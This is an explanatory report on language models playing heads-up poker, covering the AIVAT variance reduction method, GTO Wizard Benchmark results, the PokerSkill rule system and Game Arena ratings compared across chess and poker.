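In tests by Burch and colleagues, the method reduced the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes a separate test on a million hands, in which the method lowered the standard deviation of the results by 68 per cent. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this is also about a tenfold reduction. The full method requires the complete policy of at least one player, so it works well when a language model plays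 a poker program, but not when two language models play each other.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT for the GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026. They work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker study software, and the models played against the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI. This program learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and calculates its policy during play. It beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands, whereas strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 against their usual opponents.

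The company supplied the opponent, calculated the luck correction and published the results. It benefits commercially if chatbots lose to its product, but has less obvious reason to favour one language model over another. Other researchers can test their own programs through a public interface, but they can't inspect GTO Wizard AI's policy. The program's win over Slumbot is good evidence that it is strong, but the paper reports no match against people to support calling it superhuman.

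Each model played 5,000 hands and started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt described the cards, bets and legal actions in text and identified the opponent as a solver. The models had no calculators or other tools. Running GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915.

| Player | Result adjusted for luck, bb/100 | Chips won or lost, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 | −26.3 |
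| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | −54.9 |
| Program that always folds | −64.6 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | −173.1 |
| Program that acts at random | −284.9 | −301.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each finished more than 1,000 big blinds ahead in chips. Without the correction, two general-purpose models would have appeared to beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world. Even in the adjusted results, the order of the top three could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent margin is about 6 bb/100 for GPT-5.3 and 8.6 for Claude.

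The program that always folds loses slightly less than the 75 bb/100 that folding every hand would cost in blinds, probably because its opponent sometimes folds first. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much, so it would have done better to fold every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost only a quarter as much. Written reasoning seems to account for a large part of the improvement, since GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without it and 17.8 with it.

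### Misread cards and predictable play

Provost and colleagues looked for the causes of these losses in the models' explanations and choices. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. This overstates the hand's strength, because two cards of the same suit are more likely to form a flush. The error usually began before the flop and persisted for the rest of the hand. Every model tested made such errors, and older models made worse ones. GPT-4, for example, once described a board with three fives as "five-of-a-kind".

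The notation may partly explain the suit error. In all five printed examples, the second card is a spade, which the prompt writes as "s". Poker players also use "s" for "suited", so Ah6s, the ace of hearts and six of spades, looks much like A6s, an ace and six of the same suit. If this is the cause, writing the cards differently might prevent many of the errors. The notation would not explain the cases in which a model mistook cards of the same suit for cards of different suits.

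In chess, a model that loses track of a piece often makes an illegal move, which reveals the error. A poker model can misread its cards and still make a legal bet, so researchers may not notice the mistake unless they check its reasoning.

The models also mixed their actions too little. When the opponent raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. This made its re-raises predictable, as GPT-4's had been against the model trained on PokerBench. According to Provost and colleagues, the models seem to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering the other hands they would play the same way.

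This second fault, mixing sound actions in the wrong proportions, can't explain much of the loss to GTO Wizard AI. It is a frequency mistake, which doesn't reduce expected winnings against an opponent that doesn't adapt, so the scores reflect only value mistakes.

GPT-5.3 lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands to an opponent that made no attempt to exploit it, and an opponent that adapted to its habits could win more. A model's score on the benchmark is therefore roughly a lower bound on how much it can be exploited. The researchers hope to add an adaptive opponent to measure frequency mistakes, in which a model takes an action too often or too rarely.

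### PokerSkill: expert rules around a language model

Li and colleagues released PokerSkill in May 2026 to reduce value mistakes without training the model or consulting a solver during play. They argue that a model may have learned many poker principles and still apply the wrong one to a particular hand, so they wrote a program that analyses the situation and gives the model the principles that apply.

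At each decision after the flop, the program goes through four steps:

1. It labels the situation, choosing among 23 classes of hand and about 60 patterns of earlier betting.
2. It adds the advice for those labels to the prompt.
3. It works out how much more betting the hand can justify, and lists the reasonable actions.
4. It checks that the action the language model chooses is legal.

The third step uses a budget:

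remaining budget = starting budget − Σ weights of the bets so far

With the top pair and the best side card, for example, a player usually starts with an attack budget of 3. A bet of 90 per cent of the pot uses about 1.1, so two such bets leave about 0.8, and the program becomes unlikely to allow a third. A separate defence budget limits how many bets the model can call. Before the flop, the program supplies a table showing how often to raise, call or fold with each hand.

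Li and colleagues tested the system against GTO Wizard AI with the same luck correction. They report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the table shows them in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

| Language model | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| None (the program takes the first action on its list) | – | −13.2 |

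The last row shows that the researchers' rules without a language model achieve the same result as GPT-5.5 without the rules. Combining the two improves on either alone by 7.5 bb/100. Combining the rules with Claude Opus 4.6 improves on the model alone by 12.4 bb/100 and on the rules alone by 5.2. The rules contribute at least as much as the language model in every case.

The rules alone might do even better with a less crude way of choosing from the list. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated the two contributions. Giving the model only the labels, without limiting its actions, would show how much of the gain comes from correcting its reading of the cards. Choosing at random from the listed actions would show how much the model's judgement adds.

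The program sometimes leaves the model very little to decide. In one printed hand, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs and raised before the flop, giving only "GTO range table" as its explanation. The flop was a seven, a six and a jack. The program labelled the hand a strong draw, meaning it had a good chance of improving, and listed one option, a bet of a quarter of the pot. GPT-5.5 bet 5 big blinds into a pot of 18, slightly more than a quarter.

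PokerSkill needs no solver during play, but its rules draw on years of studying equilibrium strategy by at least one of the researchers, an experienced player. PokerSkill is good evidence that expert advice helps a language model play poker, but weaker evidence that the model already had the skill and only needed a prompt to bring it out.

Cicero's planner chose the orders and its language model wrote messages to fit them, whereas PokerSkill's program describes the situation and narrows the options, and its language model makes the final choice. Cicero's planner also examined how other players might respond, which PokerSkill's program doesn't do. Li and colleagues found hands in which PokerSkill's model made reasonable bets on the flop and turn, but the system hadn't planned for a raise on the river, and when one came the model had too little of its budget left to continue.

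With PokerSkill, all three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, but that doesn't mean they would beat Slumbot. The test also doesn't measure whether PokerSkill's rules make a model easier to exploit. The rules tie each class of hand to a certain amount of betting, and the code is public, so an opponent could study it and infer something about the model's cards from its bets.

### Matches between models in Game Arena

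GTO Wizard's published results only cover models up to early 2026. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have played poker against each other in Game Arena, the platform that Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched with chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) reports ratings for 39 models across ten games, from chess and checkers to bargaining. Its poker ratings cover 28 of these models.

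A poker match consists of 100 hands between two models. Each pair of models can play up to 200 matches, but the platform stops scheduling them once it is clear which model is better. In total, the models played 29,932 matches, or about three million hands. These cost just over $1 million, almost three-quarters of the spending on all ten games.

AIVAT could not be used for pairs of language models, so the platform had them play each deal twice, with the seats swapped the second time. Neither model then benefits overall from better cards, but this helps much less than AIVAT. Taking the paired deals into account narrowed the margins of error for poker by about 10 per cent, which means the same precision could be reached with roughly a fifth fewer matches.

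GPT-6 Astra has the highest poker rating, 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, but their margins of error overlap. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is set at zero, and the next weakest has 187. Luck makes the range of ratings much narrower at poker than at chess, where it runs from 0 to 1,648. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-6 Astra would win only about 81 per cent of its poker matches against the second-weakest model.

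The ratings also don't measure how much a model wins. Winning a match by one chip counts the same as winning by several stacks, so a model can earn a good rating by winning small amounts often and losing large amounts occasionally. The ratings don't show how close GPT-6 Astra is to the strongest poker programs either, because Game Arena's pool contains only language models. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI and is rated only 27 points below GPT-6 Astra. This hints that the newer model would also lose, but a direct match would be far better evidence.

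### Does rank at chess predict rank at poker?

Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate each game's demands from 0 to 5. Chess averaged 4.9 for planning and 0.5 for reasoning about uncertainty, while poker averaged 2.9 and 4.9. If these demands call on different abilities, a model's rank at one game should be a poor guide to its rank at the other.

The published ratings fit this expectation. For the 28 models rated at both games, the correlation between their ranks is 0.34, on a scale where 1 means the same order in both games and 0 means no relation. The table shows some of the largest differences.

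| Model | Rank at chess, of 28 | Rank at poker, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 12 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for much of the mismatch between chess and poker results. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.58. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a close relative of both, came third at chess and fifth at poker, so the other two models' poor poker results may come from a specific fault in how they bet rather than a general weakness at games with hidden cards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also lost more than the leading GPT and Claude models in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which suggests that its low rank isn't just bad luck.

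Hidden cards may not be the main reason that models rank differently at chess and poker. The same 28 models' ranks at chess and checkers have a correlation of 0.57, although players see the whole board in both games. Chess seems to be unusual for language models, perhaps because developers include different amounts of it in their training data. A high rank at chess is therefore only a moderate guide to a model's rank at any other game, and poker is not clearly an exception without the two Gemini models.

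Plomecka and colleagues also compare two models whose overall ratings were almost equal in an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, but lost all eight games of chess and 118 of 200 poker matches. In a sample of 2,000 poker hands, Claude bet or raised in about half of its actions, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

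How long the models reasoned may explain part of this pattern. In the four board games where Claude did well, it wrote roughly two to three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol before each move. At poker, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more than twice as much as Claude. Reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, because the two wrote similar amounts at chess and GPT-5.6 Sol won every game. Researchers would need to give both models the same amount of reasoning in every game to separate ability from reasoning length.
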